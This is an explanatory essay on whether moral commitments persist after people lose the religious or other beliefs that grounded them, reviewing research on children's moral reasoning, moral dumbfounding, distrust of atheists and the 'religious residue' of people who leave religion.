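# Whether moral commitments survive the loss of the beliefs that grounded them

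## What it means for a belief to ground a moral commitment

Many people explain their morality by pointing to a belief about the world. A Christian may say that stealing is wrong because God forbids it. A judge may say that criminals deserve punishment because they acted of their own free will, and a communist may say that the party's demands are just because history is moving toward a classless society. These beliefs about God, free will and history are grounding beliefs, which a person or tradition gives as the basis of a moral commitment. A commitment is a value or rule that someone endorses and tends to act on. People lose grounding beliefs when they leave churches, resign from parties, or change their minds about how the brain works. Psychologists, sociologists and historians have studied what happens to the commitments afterwards, and their findings bear on an old philosophical dispute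 over whether morality needs a foundation outside itself.

*Religion, Ethics and the Implications for Moral Education* (Kunzman, 2003) re-examines an interview with Sam, an 11-year-old conservative Mennonite, which the psychologist Larry Nucci described in 2001. Sam gave a religious belief as his reason for insisting that nobody may steal: "because God said that thou shalt not steal and that goes for everybody". When the interviewer asked whether stealing would be all right if God had said nothing about it, Sam said no.

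If Sam stops believing in God, his first answer implies that the rule against stealing loses its support, while his second implies that it loses very little. Both answers can be sincere, because "God forbids it" can support a rule in more than one way.

### Justifying, motivating and defining

A belief justifies a commitment when it is the reason the person gives. Nucci's interviews mostly concern this kind of support. Interviewers asked children and adolescents aged 9 to 17, from conservative Mennonite, Dutch Reformed Calvinist, Orthodox Jewish and Conservative Jewish backgrounds, whether it would be right for religious authorities to drop the rule against stealing and whether stealing would be wrong for followers of a religion without such a rule. They also asked whether stealing would be wrong if God or scripture had never mentioned it, and whether it would be right if God had commanded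 it. Over 90% of the children thought that moral transgressions were wrong even for people whose religion had no rule about them. 40% of the Mennonite children's justifications and 75% of the Jewish children's referred to the harm or injustice of the act itself.

In the 1970s, the psychologist Elliot Turiel began a long series of experiments in which he and his collaborators asked children whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that by their fourth birthday, and often earlier, most children thought hitting and stealing were wrong even if the teacher allowed them, but calling the teacher by her first name was wrong only while a rule forbade it. A child who thinks this way has a reason not to hit or steal besides the teacher's rule.

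Kunzman doubts that the interviews prove as much as Nucci wanted. A child who imagines that God said nothing about stealing and still condemns it must have some other reason, but this doesn't show how much weight that reason carries when the child believes God has forbidden stealing. Kunzman therefore calls morality only "weakly independent" of religion for many believers, because their moral knowledge does not come from religion alone, yet religious considerations still count, sometimes critically. It is also hard to predict from Sam's answer whether he would still condemn theft if he lost his faith, since he answered as a believer, and imagining that God had said nothing about theft is very different from ceasing to believe that God exists.

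A belief motivates a commitment when it supplies a reward, a threat or a feeling of duty. The Hanover Historical Texts Project's *Philosophical Dictionary* (1924), a translation of Voltaire, describes a theist who is sure that God punishes crimes and rewards virtuous actions, though he does not claim to know how. *Divine Prosociality*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) of experiments in which one person decides how much money to give another, adds more worldly motives that religion may activate, such as reputation and the satisfaction of moral integrity. People who lose a motivating belief have less incentive to keep the commitment, but their opinions about right and wrong need not change. The effect should therefore appear in their conduct before it appears in their stated values, and most of all in conduct that nobody else can see, since other people still reward honesty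 after the belief is gone.

A belief defines a commitment when the commitment is about something that exists only if the belief is true. Someone who has vowed to do God's will, or to save souls, cannot carry on as before after concluding that there is no God or no soul. Writers on artificial intelligence use the term "ontological crisis" for the same problem in a machine, when its goals refer to things that are no longer in its model of the world.

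Divine command theory, the view that God is the source of morality, extends this dependence to every moral rule. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates raises the classic difficulty for this view when he asks whether acts are obligatory because the gods command them, or whether the gods command them because they are already obligatory. Children seem to lean toward the second answer. In *Children deny that God could change morality*, Reinecke and Solomon asked 129 American children whether God could change widely shared rules, such as the one against calling people mean names, and found an emerging tendency to say that God's power over morality has limits.

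Nucci's last question, about a God who commands theft or murder, got less clear answers. Ten-year-old Cathy said that stealing is wrong because it hurts people, but also that it would be fine if God said so. Faith, who was 17, could not say whether killing would be right under a different kind of God: "That changes the whole thing." Kunzman thinks the question doesn't work for these believers because, to them, God is good by definition. They don't believe in a God who commands murder, so the interviewer has in effect asked them to imagine that their own God does not exist. If he is right, the question Faith could not answer is close to the one that a real loss of faith would raise for her.

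### Collapse, decay, persistence, transfer

When people lose the belief that grounded a moral commitment, the commitment may collapse with it, decay slowly over a lifetime or over generations, persist without a new basis, or transfer to a new basis. In the last case, someone who was honest for God's sake might become honest for the sake of other people.

In Dostoevsky's novel *The Brothers Karamazov*, according to the Daily Globe's *If God does not exist everything, is permitted*, Miusov reports Ivan Karamazov's argument that people have loved one another only because they believed in immortality, and that without this belief everything would be permitted. The elder Zosima asks Ivan whether he really thinks so, and Ivan confirms it: "There is no virtue if there is no immortality." Readers disagree about whether the slogan about God and permission appears in the book at all. An article at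 Internet Infidels answers one sceptic with the Russian text of a later scene, in which Ivan's brother Dmitri recalls asking whether everything is now permitted without God and a future life. Ivan claims both that an unbeliever ought, if consistent, to become an egoist and that belief in immortality is what has in fact made people love each other. Evidence about unbelievers can count against the second claim, which is about people, without affecting the first, which is about logic.

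Writers who liken secular morality to cut flowers, which stay fresh for a time without their roots, predict that it will slowly decay. Secular humanists expect the commitments that religion used to support to survive, because they hold that concern for human welfare can support them instead.

The case for persistence comes from Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant philosopher who fled to Rotterdam. He published *Various Thoughts on the Occasion of a Comet* in 1682, nominally to refute the superstition that comets are signs of divine anger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Bayle* (2003) explains that he also attacked two beliefs he considered equally superstitious: that nobody can live morally without believing in God, and that no society can keep the peace without religion. He listed atheists known for their virtue, from Epicurus and Diagoras in antiquity to Lucilio Vanini,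 whom the authorities tortured and burned in 1619 for denying God's existence. From such cases he concluded that people act from temperament, education, custom and passion, which harden into habit, rather than from their principles, religious or secular. A society of atheists could therefore be lawful and orderly if it brought its citizens up well. It might even be more peaceful than a Christian one, because religion inflames people who think they are fighting for it.

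A list of virtuous atheists shows that people can be virtuous without believing in God, but not that such people are common, and Bayle's Christian opponents could have listed wicked ones. His psychology is the stronger part of his argument, though it does not guarantee that moral commitments persist. If education and custom keep people honest, their honesty lasts as long as that education and custom do. A writer who compares morality without religion to cut flowers can accept this and add that a society without religion will eventually stop teaching the old customs.

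Persistence, slow decay and transfer are hard to tell apart in practice. Slow decay can look like persistence for the first twenty years. Persistence and transfer may produce identical conduct, so a researcher can separate them only by asking people for their reasons, which is an imperfect method. One person's commitments can also have different outcomes. A former Mennonite could stop praying within a week, since prayer is addressed to God, but refuse to steal for the rest of his life.

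### Reasons given and causes of conduct

Bayle relied on history for his claim that principles do not move people. Psychologists have tested a related claim in the laboratory. The best-known version appears in Haidt's *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), which describes how people respond to a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, decide not to repeat it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately call this wrong and then look for reasons. They bring up inbreeding, then remember the contraception. They also bring up emotional damage, which the story rules out. In the end, many say that they cannot explain why it is wrong but just know that it is. Haidt and his colleagues named this moral dumbfounding.

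Haidt argues that a moral judgment usually comes from intuition. The judgment appears suddenly in consciousness, with a feeling of approval or disapproval, and the person is not aware of having taken any steps to reach it. Reasoning comes afterwards, when somebody asks for a justification, and the person then builds a case for the judgment, as a lawyer would, instead of looking for the truth. Haidt allows that people sometimes reason their way past an intuition, mainly when it is weak and they have mental capacity to spare, and that they sometimes acquire a new one by imagining themselves in another person's place. He thinks both are rare when people reflect alone. Far more often, in his view, other people change our judgments, by argument or simply by having judgments of their own.

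Turiel and two colleagues found in 1991 that young adults who thought life begins at conception generally opposed abortion, while those who thought it begins later generally did not. The belief about conception could ground the opposition, but Haidt points out that the same correlation would arise if a gut feeling against abortion came first and led people to the belief. In that case, refuting the belief would leave the feeling intact, and the person would find another reason to oppose abortion.

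Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, challenged the basis of the evidence for moral dumbfounding. They found that participants tended not to believe that sex between the siblings was harmless, even though the story stipulated that it was. These participants had a reason for their verdict, but the interviewer disallowed it by repeatedly telling them that no harm was done. Under this pressure they showed all the signs of dumbfounding, but later took back what they had said. Once the researchers accounted for participants' beliefs about harm and moral norms, their estimate of how many were truly dumbfounded fell to about zero, compared with 68% in Haidt's original study.

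McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Just wrong?* that that original study had 30 participants and never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. They still defend the phenomenon, arguing that Royzman's criteria for excluding participants were too loose and wrongly excluded about half of those they screened out. They also surveyed people outside the West, counting them as dumbfounded only if they chose the answer that the act was wrong but they could not think of a reason. Half of 42 Chinese students did so for at least one of four stories, as did 49% of 181 Indian participants. For any single story, the share ranged from 11% to 31%.

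Dumbfounding probably happens, but much less often than the early figure implied. The dispute matters here because on Royzman's account the judgment rested on a belief that incest damages families, and someone who lost that belief might change their mind. On Haidt's account they mostly would not. Both accounts give grounds for distrusting the interviews, since participants either denied having reasons they did have, as Royzman holds, or gave reasons that had not led to their judgments, as Haidt holds. Everyone in these experiments was also judging strangers in a story, which differs from deciding whether to steal.

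### Reading the evidence

One recurring problem in studies of people who have lost a belief is that these people were often different to begin with. A teenager who dislikes being told what to do is more likely to leave a strict church. If she says in a survey at thirty that she cares little for obedience, that attitude may have caused her to leave rather than resulted from leaving. Researchers can reduce this problem by questioning the same people before and after they lose the belief, but this takes years and few have done it.

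People who leave a religion also tend to lose a community, including the weekly meeting, the friends, the collection plate and the people who would notice a lapse. If a former churchgoer gives less to charity, the cause may be the lost belief, or it may be that nobody asks him anymore. *Reflections on Religious Belief and Prosociality (2012)*, a comment on a review by the psychologist Luke Galen, raises the question of whether social support should count as part of the religious factor or as something separate. Someone studying what religion does for people can reasonably include it, but would have to separate it out to find the effect of the belief alone.

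What people report about their moral behavior can differ from what they do. Norenzayan and Shariff (2008), in *The origin and evolution of religious prosociality*, observed that religious people describe themselves in surveys as more helpful than others do, but that in experiments on actual helping the link appears mainly when reputation is at stake. Kelly, Kramer and Shariff (2024), in *Religiosity predicts prosociality, especially when measured by self-report*, pooled 701 results covering 811,663 people and found that religiosity was associated with helpfulness, more strongly when researchers relied on people's own accounts. An ex-believer who reports less generosity than before may therefore be giving less, or may have stopped exaggerating. This is why it is useful to distinguish endorsement, meaning what people say they value, from conduct.

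Experiments avoid some of these problems. A researcher can randomly assign people to read either an argument against life after death or a text about gardening, and then give everyone a chance to cheat at a game. Because assignment is random, the groups should not differ beforehand, and no one has lost a religious community. But the argument may not have persuaded anyone. A manipulation check measures whether the experiment changed the belief it was meant to change, for example by asking participants about the afterlife at the end. If the check shows no change, equal cheating in both groups is not evidence about how much the belief matters. Even a successful check usually records only a small shift on a questionnaire a few minutes after the reading, which is a poor approximation of losing one's faith.

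To say how much a result matters, researchers report an effect size, often written *d*. It is the difference between the averages of two groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average:

$$d = \frac{\text{average of group A} - \text{average of group B}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

If one group gives away 12 coins on average and the other 10, and the standard deviation is 4, then *d* is 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 69% of the more generous group would then give more than the other group's average. At a *d* of 0.2, the figure is 58%, only slightly above the 50% expected if the groups didn't differ. A related measure, *g*, corrects for small samples. *d* is worth checking because in a large enough study even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce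 a difference as big.

Publication bias is the distortion that arises when studies that find an effect are published more often than studies that do not. Suppose a belief has no influence on cheating and a hundred laboratories test for one. By the usual standard of significance, about five will find an effect by luck. If journals publish only those five, readers will see consistent evidence for an effect that does not exist. Small studies make the distortion worse, since only a large difference can reach significance in a small sample.

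Shariff et al. looked for traces of missing studies and adjusted their estimates accordingly in a review of religious priming, which means bringing religious ideas to mind before measuring behaviour. The review covered 93 studies and 11,653 participants. They concluded that priming has robust effects, including on helping others, but does not reliably affect people who are not religious. This is roughly what one would expect if reminders of God motivate people through beliefs they already hold, and stop working on someone who has given those beliefs up.

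## What people expect of unbelievers: distrust of atheists

Bayle's contemporary John Locke trusted atheists much less than Bayle did. In his *Letter Concerning Toleration* of 1689, he wrote that promises, covenants and oaths "can have no hold upon an Atheist", and concluded that people who deny God should not be tolerated. Locke thought these commitments depended on belief in God, so he predicted that atheists would not keep them. Many people still make the same prediction.

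### How many people think morality needs God

Since 2002, the Pew Research Center has asked people whether or not it is necessary to believe in God to be moral and have good values. *The Global God Divide* (2020) reports Pew's 2019 survey of 38,426 people in 34 countries. The median share across countries who thought belief necessary was 45%. People in poorer countries were more likely to think so. The Christian Post contrasts Kenya, which had the lowest economic output per person in the survey and a share of about 95%, with wealthy Sweden, where the share was 9%. The American share was 44%, down 14 points since 2002, which was the largest drop of any country surveyed, according to Christianity Today's *Lukewarm Faith Shrinks as More Say Religion Is ‘Very Important’* (2020).

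The share of Americans who think belief in God is necessary for morality has kept falling, from 34% in 2022 to 31% in the spring of 2025, when Pew surveyed 25 countries. *In the U.S. and other countries, fewer people now say it's necessary* (Evans, 2026) reports the 2025 results, which again vary widely by country. In Indonesia, 99% held this view, as did 94% in Kenya, 85% in India and 80% in South Africa, compared with 22% in the United Kingdom and 21% in Germany.

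Respondents who answer yes can mean different things. Someone who regards worship as a moral duty will think an atheist falls short morally, without expecting him to steal. Someone else may agree with Locke that people who fear no God will cheat when they can. Respondents also know which answer sounds tolerant. Psychologists have therefore tried to find out what people really expect of atheists without asking for their opinion of them.

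### The conjunction error

In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published an experiment about Linda, an outspoken and politically active single woman. They asked people whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or to be both a bank teller and a feminist. Most people chose the second answer, which cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

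In *Do You Believe in Atheists?*, Gervais, Shariff and Norenzayan (2011) measured distrust of atheists by having participants read about a man called Richard, who backs his car into a parked van. People are watching, so he pretends to write down his insurance details and leaves a blank note on the windscreen. Later he finds a wallet, sees that nobody is looking, takes the money and throws the wallet away. Participants were asked whether Richard is more probably "a teacher" or "a teacher and an atheist".

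Imagine 1,000 men who behave like Richard, of whom 40 are teachers. If 10 of those teachers are atheists, the chance that Richard is a teacher is 4% and the chance that he is a teacher and an atheist is 1%. Even if all 40 teachers were atheists, the second answer would only tie with the first. In general,

$$P(\text{teacher and atheist}) = P(\text{teacher}) \times P(\text{atheist, given teacher}) \le P(\text{teacher})$$

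since no probability is greater than 1. People who choose the longer answer have made what psychologists call a conjunction error. They seem to make it because they judge by resemblance: Richard doesn't sound much like a teacher, but if he sounds like their idea of an atheist, the longer answer feels like a better description of him.

A researcher can learn little from a single error, because some people get such puzzles wrong whatever the wording. Others may read "a teacher" as "a teacher who is not an atheist", and so have made no mistake. The researchers therefore gave randomly chosen groups different endings to the longer answer, such as "a Christian" or "a Muslim". Carelessness and odd readings should affect every group about equally, so if people make the error more often for atheists than for Christians, it is probably because Richard seems more like an atheist than a Christian.

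The first people to answer this question were 105 students at the University of British Columbia, in one of the least religious parts of North America. Their odds of making the error were about 22 times higher when the longer answer mentioned an atheist than when it mentioned a Christian, and 5 times higher than when it mentioned a Muslim. When it mentioned a rapist, the error rate did not differ reliably from the rate for atheists. These comparisons are very imprecise because each version had only 26 or 27 students. The true multiple for atheists compared with Christians could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 427, and a sample this small cannot show that people distrust atheists as much as rapists.

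Later experiments in the same paper ruled out some other explanations. When Richard was merely unpleasant, with flaking skin and phlegm on his tie, only 3.4% of students made the error for an atheist, so they were not linking atheists with unpleasantness in general. When the wrongdoer was a woman called Sarah, students made the error more often for an atheist than for a feminist or a Jewish person, although students from the same university had rated all three groups as about equally warm and competent.

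Students who believed more strongly in God were more likely to make the error for atheists. This link disappeared once the researchers controlled for how much each student agreed that people behave better when they feel God is watching. That fits Locke's argument that atheists are dangerous because they lack a motive for honesty. However, correlations among the 46 students whose longer answer mentioned an atheist cannot show that belief in a watching God causes the distrust.

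### Thirteen countries, and the atheists in them

Gervais next ran five experiments with 1,152 Americans, published in 2014 as *Everything Is Permitted?*. For many kinds of immoral act, participants judged the wrongdoer to be more typical of atheists than of the eleven comparison groups. Atheist participants made the same judgment.

Gervais, Xygalatas and colleagues (2017), in *Global evidence of extreme intuitive moral prejudice against atheists*, then took the method to 13 countries and 3,256 people, many of them students, with an average age of 25. The wrongdoer was now a man who tortured animals as a child and went on to murder and mutilate five homeless people. Half the participants could choose "a teacher" or a teacher who does not believe in God, and the other half "a teacher" or a teacher who is a religious believer. The researchers' statistical model put the error rate at 58% for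 the unbeliever and 30% for the believer. Some of the national estimates were as follows:

| Country | Participants | Error rate, unbeliever | Error rate, believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 395 | 77% | 34% |
| United Arab Emirates | 144 | 71% | 24% |
| China | 207 | 70% | 43% |
| United States | 198 | 64% | 26% |
| United Kingdom | 148 | 48% | 30% |
| New Zealand | 161 | 43% | 31% |
| Finland | 993 | 29% | 27% |

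Finland is the clearest exception. Its sample was by far the largest, so the lack of an effect there is unlikely to be due to a small sample. In New Zealand, the evidence of bias against atheists was weaker than elsewhere but in the same direction. The Dutch, Czechs and Australians, who are also largely secular, all showed the bias clearly, so low religiosity in a country does not by itself remove it.

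The result for atheist participants attracted the most interest. For people who rated their belief in God at 0 out of 100, the model predicted error rates of 52% for the unbeliever and 28% for the believer, nearly the same gap as for everyone else. But the model based this estimate partly on data from participants at other levels of belief. When the researchers analyzed only the 553 people who had answered zero, the rates were 61% and 50%. The gap was in the same direction, with a probability of 0.999 according to the model, but less than half as wide. Atheists probably share the stereotype to some degree, and the smaller gap is the safer estimate of its strength among them.

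The researchers ran three follow-up experiments to answer objections to the design. People still linked wrongdoing with unbelief when the offence was as minor as leaving a restaurant without paying. They thought the killer was more likely to disbelieve in God than in evolution, horoscopes, the safety of vaccines or global warming, so they were not suspicious of doubters in general. In the third experiment, people thought a priest who had molested boys for decades was more likely to disbelieve in God than to believe. Unlike the main study, these three were not preregistered, meaning the researchers had not published their plans and predictions in advance.

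### Does the error measure distrust?

The conjunction task measures which group people think a wrongdoer resembles, which is different from how much they distrust the group's members. Suppose a man thinks that one in a million believers and two in a million atheists become serial killers. If there are equal numbers of each, he should say that a serial killer is twice as likely to be an atheist as a believer, but he has no reason to worry about the atheist next door. We therefore cannot infer from the error rates for murder how much people would trust an ordinary atheist with a wallet.

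The 2017 study also compared unbelievers with believers and had no neutral group. The gap it found might arise because many people think a true believer would not commit murder. The experiment with the priest fits this reading well. If a priest molests children for decades, people may conclude that he can't really have believed, whatever he preached. They would then be judging belief by conduct, and need not particularly fear people who call themselves atheists.

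More direct measures support the distrust reading, at least for religious observers. Gervais, Shariff and Norenzayan asked a national sample of 351 American adults how trustworthy various groups were. Respondents trusted atheists less than they trusted gay men, whom they found more disgusting. Even the 58 people with no religious affiliation trusted atheists somewhat less than people in general, but the 49 respondents who did not believe in God showed no distrust of atheists. Gervais and his co-authors on the 2017 study suggest that people often cannot observe their own intuitions and give answers that sound acceptable. Another possibility is that atheists know the stereotype without believing it, since anyone who grows up with stories of godless villains learns it.

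People may also be judging atheists by what their own religion requires of its members. *Tolerating the “doubting Thomas”* (Hughes, Grossmann and Cohen, 2015) reports surveys of 41 countries in which Protestants and Muslims, whose traditions emphasise belief, had more negative attitudes to atheists than Jews and Hindus, whose traditions emphasise practice. In an experiment, Protestants thought less of a person for not believing, while Jews thought less of a person for not practising. It is hard to explain why Jewish participants cared more about practice if people distrust atheists only because atheists do not believe God is watching them.

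### Belief in belief

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the phrase "belief in belief" for the view that faith is good, whether or not one has it. In *Belief in belief*, Gervais, McKay and colleagues (2025) looked for this view among 3,804 people in eight fairly secular countries: Canada, China, Czechia, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden, the United Kingdom and Vietnam. This time they did not use a description of a criminal.

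The 2025 study relied on a pattern that the philosopher Joshua Knobe discovered. When a company's boss adopts a policy purely for profit, knowing it will damage the environment, most people say he damaged it intentionally. When the policy happens to help the environment instead, they are much less inclined to say he helped it intentionally. People seem readier to call a side effect intentional when they think it is bad. In the 2025 study, a newspaper editor publishes a story about religion to make money and says she doesn't care how it affects anyone's faith. In one version some readers stop believing in God, and in the other some start. Participants then say whether the editor intended this.

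The odds of a yes were 1.42 times as high when readers lost their faith as when they gained it. If 40% of people had said yes about readers who gained faith, about 49% would have said yes about readers who lost it. The effect was strongest in Britain and practically absent in Vietnam. It was about as strong among atheists as among other participants, which the researchers took as evidence that even atheists intuitively prefer belief.

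Quillien (2025), in *Intention judgments are not a reliable measure of intuitive preferences*, objects that people do not always attribute more intention to bad outcomes. In an earlier experiment, people read about the head of a company in Nazi Germany who either went along with a policy that made it easier to send people to concentration camps, or refused. They were more likely to call his refusal intentional than his compliance. In another, a man correctly guesses a ten-digit code by luck. People said that he acted intentionally if the code stopped a nuclear explosion, but not if it won him a lottery. Quillien points out that, by the logic of the 2025 study he criticizes, these people would have to prefer concentration camps and nuclear explosions.

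Gervais, McKay and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Quillien*, agree that several things can influence such judgments, as their original article had said. They had already considered that people might see more intention in whatever breaks a social norm, so that an atheist could show the pattern just by knowing that society disapproves of losing faith. They thought this less likely in countries where norms in favour of religion are weak. They also point out that the editor task and the conjunction task lead to similar conclusions, although the original article concedes that the conjunction results have other possible explanations. The agreement is some evidence for those conclusions, because the tasks have different flaws. But the preference that the editor task is supposed to detect is small and indirect, and Quillien's counterexamples are a good reason not to treat it as established.

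### What unbelievers say they value

Ståhl (2021), in *The amoral atheist?*, studied how atheists think about right and wrong, which none of these experiments did. He ran four online surveys, two small ones in the United States and two large ones covering 4,193 people in the United States and Sweden. He compared people who said there is a God with people who said there is none, and left those who did not know out of the large surveys.

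Participants answered a questionnaire about five kinds of moral concern, known as moral foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Psychologists call the last three the binding foundations because they hold a group together. Believers endorsed the binding foundations considerably more than disbelievers did in both countries, and the difference remained after Ståhl controlled for political views. In the last survey, which had almost equal numbers of believers and disbelievers, disbelief explained 11% of the variation in scores on the binding foundations (a *d* of roughly 0.7) and less than 1% on care and fairness (a *d* below 0.2). The two groups also differed very little in how much they valued liberty or saw basing beliefs on evidence as a moral matter.

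The small surveys included a scale of amorality, which asked people, for example, how willing they were to act unethically to get ahead. Less religious people scored no higher on it than more religious people. This is the closest Ståhl comes to testing for Richard's vices, and the result contradicts the stereotype, although a dishonest person might lie on such a questionnaire.

Disbelievers were, however, more inclined than believers to judge acts such as killing, torture, treason and abortion by their consequences. Participants were asked whether each act is always wrong, or is permissible or even obligatory when it would do more good than harm. The difference was modest, about half the size of the one for the binding foundations. Ståhl suggests that it may contribute to atheists' bad reputation, since other research has found that people who reason this way are seen as less empathetic.

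The stereotype is therefore a distorted view of a real difference. Someone who regards obedience and loyalty as central to morality will find less of them among unbelievers, and may call this a lack of morals. But Ståhl doubts that disbelief produces the difference. Disbelievers more often grew up in places where few people made visible sacrifices for their religion, and they tended to score higher on a test of analytic thinking. When he controlled for both, the share of the variation in binding values that disbelief explained fell from 11% to 1.5%. Upbringing and habits of thought may lead people both to disbelieve and to care less about authority. Ståhl questioned each person only once and did not separate people who had lost a faith from people who never had one, so his surveys cannot show how losing a faith affects anyone's values.

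### What the expectation can cause

The belief that atheists are capable of anything is evidence about the people who hold it. A poll in which 99% of Indonesians say God is necessary for morality doesn't measure how Indonesian atheists behave, and neither does an error rate of 77% in India. Even atheists who share the suspicion have absorbed the idea from others, and have no special knowledge of what other atheists do.

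The expectation nevertheless affects unbelievers' lives. In a 2019 Gallup poll that Ståhl cites, 60% of Americans said they would vote for a qualified atheist for president, while at least 93% would vote for a Black, Catholic or Jewish candidate. In the last of the 2011 experiments, 40 Canadian students chose between a religious woman and an atheist for two jobs. They preferred the religious woman as a daycare worker but leaned toward the atheist as a waitress, a job that seemed to require less trust.

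People who expect this treatment have a reason to hide their unbelief. *A cross-national analysis of demographic variation in belief in God*, a study of 22 countries, warns that even anonymous surveys may undercount atheists, and notes that some states criminalize apostasy and blasphemy, in some cases on pain of death. Concealment also distorts comparisons like Ståhl's. Unbelievers who hide are counted as believers, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are. Those who answer openly may care least about their community's approval, which would make unbelievers as a whole appear less attached to loyalty and authority than they are.

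## People who leave their religion

Unlike Ståhl, psychologists who study leaving a religion distinguish people who gave up a faith ("dones") from people who never had one ("nones"), although surveys often use "nones" for everybody without a religion. They compare both groups with people who are religious now. If moral commitments disappeared along with the religion that grounded them, dones would come to resemble nones. When dones stay closer to believers than nones are, psychologists call this religious residue.

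Suppose believers score 7 out of 10 on average on a questionnaire about loyalty, formerly religious people 5, and never-religious people 4. The formerly religious may once have scored 7 and lost two points after leaving, with their remaining one-point lead over the never-religious due to their former religion. Or they may have scored 5 all along, and left partly because they cared less about loyalty than the rest of the congregation. A single survey cannot distinguish these cases, but repeated surveys could, because scores would fall only in the first. Even a fall would not prove that leaving caused it. Many people give up their religion in late adolescence, when they also leave home, and leaving home might weaken their loyalties whether or not they kept their faith. Researchers therefore also need to follow people of the same age who stayed religious.

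### What leavers give up

People who leave a religion often still believe in God. Pew Research Center (2024) found that most religiously unaffiliated Americans believe in God or another higher power, though very few regularly attend services. Bielefeld University's *Deconversion* describes a study, begun in 2002, of 129 people who had left religious groups in Germany and the United States. Of those who joined no new organisation, 59% of the Germans and 36% of the Americans wanted to live without religion. Nearly all the other Germans and 40% of the Americans still practised in private, while the remaining Americans felt drawn to new religious ideas. The project began with people leaving strict and fundamentalist groups, so these percentages may not hold for people who drift away from an ordinary parish.

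Most studies of religious residue sort people by whether they identify as religious, so their formerly religious group includes many people who still hold religious beliefs. If a former Baptist refuses to steal and still thinks that God forbids it, her honesty has not survived the loss of the belief that grounded it, because she still holds that belief.

Other leavers were never very committed to their religion. *Morality, Spirituality, and Residual Religion* (2026), a poster on a March 2025 survey of 1,304 American adults, found that only 20% of formerly religious participants said they had once been deeply committed to religious beliefs and practices. Some may have played down a commitment that now embarrasses them, but if the figure is even roughly right, the typical leaver did not go through a crisis of faith. Some leavers also return, between 17% and 27% in four recent studies cited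 by *The Tides of Religion* (Cranney, Dyer and colleagues, 2024), a review for the Wheatley Institute, which exists partly to strengthen religion.

### Giving money and time

*Religious residue* (Van Tongeren, DeWall and colleagues, 2021; online 2020) gave the effect its name. Its first study included 3,071 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, about 21% of whom used to be religious. According to *People who have lost their religion show “residues” of religious past* (Young, 2020), currently religious people in all three places rated themselves as the most helpful, never-religious people as the least, and formerly religious people in between. Since religious people tend to describe themselves as more helpful than their conduct suggests, former believers may have kept only the habit of describing themselves that way.

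The next study therefore gave 1,626 people from the same places a chance to be generous. They were split equally into religious, formerly religious and never-religious groups. Participants could donate part of their payment to Save the Children, and could spend 5 to 15 extra minutes on another survey. Religious participants donated the most money, and formerly religious participants donated more than never-religious ones. Young reports that, among those who volunteered for the extra survey, religious people offered more minutes than either of the other groups.

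Young objects that the researchers in both studies asked about religious identity first. This may have reminded current and former believers of the kindness their religion expects of them, so that they rated themselves as kinder or gave more than they otherwise would have. Van Tongeren replied that such an effect is unlikely because participants answered many different questions, but Young doesn't think this rules it out. The review of religious priming by Shariff and his colleagues partly supports Van Tongeren, since it found that religious reminders do not reliably affect people who are not religious. If former believers are like other nonreligious people in this respect, the order of questions could exaggerate the generosity of current believers but would not explain why former believers gave more than people who had never believed. But former believers may respond differently from other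 nonreligious people, particularly if many of them still believe in God. Asking half the participants about religion only at the end would show whether the order of questions affects the results.

For their last study, Van Tongeren and his colleagues used annual surveys of 31,604 New Zealanders from 2009 to 2017. Religious people were about twice as likely as nonreligious people to volunteer. From one year to the next, participants were much more likely to lose their religion and still volunteer than to lose it and stop. Leaving a religion evidently does not make most volunteers quit within a year. But volunteering may be a habit that people of any belief seldom drop from one year to the next. Young makes the related point that being a volunteer can be part of anyone's identity, religious or not. Suppose 80 out of 100 volunteers who leave their religion are still volunteering a year later.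 Leaving has had no effect if 80 out of 100 volunteers who stay religious also continue, but a considerable effect if 95 do.

An experiment in Spain found no residue of religion in people who had left it. Brañas-Garza, Espín and Neuman (2014), in *Religious Pro-Sociality?*, sent interviewers to homes across Granada, where 766 adults played three games for real money. In the dictator game, a player divides €20 with an anonymous stranger, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the stranger can reject the offer, in which case neither gets anything. In the trust game, one player can hand over €10, which the researchers turn into €40 for a second player, who then decides whether to send some back. Players wrote their decisions in private and sealed them in envelopes, and the researchers paid one participant in ten.

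Of the 240 players with no religion, 94 had grown up Catholic. They did not differ significantly from the lifelong nonreligious in any of the five decisions. The researchers thought religious priming was unlikely because the interview had more than 100 questions on many topics, and Van Tongeren made a similar argument about his own studies. The comparison can rule out a large residue in the Spanish experiment, but it is too small to rule out a modest one. With groups of 94 and 146, a true effect size of *d* = 0.2 would fail to reach significance about two times in three.

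The trust game comes closest to testing Locke's prediction that atheists will not keep their word. The second player holds a stranger's money, and nobody will ever know what he does with it. People without a religion sent money back about as often as believers did. This is much less direct evidence than observing whether Sam, the Mennonite boy who thought stealing was wrong whatever God said, would steal after losing his faith.

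### Loyalty, authority and tradition

Ståhl's surveys suggested that believers and disbelievers differ more in their values than in their treatment of strangers, so the values of people who leave a religion have more room to change. *Religious Identity and Morality* (2021) reports three studies of the moral foundations, with 312, 957 and 2,071 participants. In the two smaller studies, currently religious people endorsed the foundations most, formerly religious people less, and never-religious people least. The largest study used the National Study of Youth and Religion, which surveyed young Americans four times between adolescence and their mid-to-late twenties. It also found religious residue, meaning that people who left their religion kept some of the moral views associated with it.

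Two of the researchers summarised the work in *Faith still shapes morals and values even after people are done with religion*, published in The Conversation. Formerly religious people fell between religious and never-religious people in how strongly they endorsed each moral foundation, except for fairness, which they endorsed about as much as religious people did. Ståhl had found hardly any difference between believers and disbelievers on care and fairness, so the differences between the three groups are probably small on those two foundations and larger on loyalty, authority and purity.

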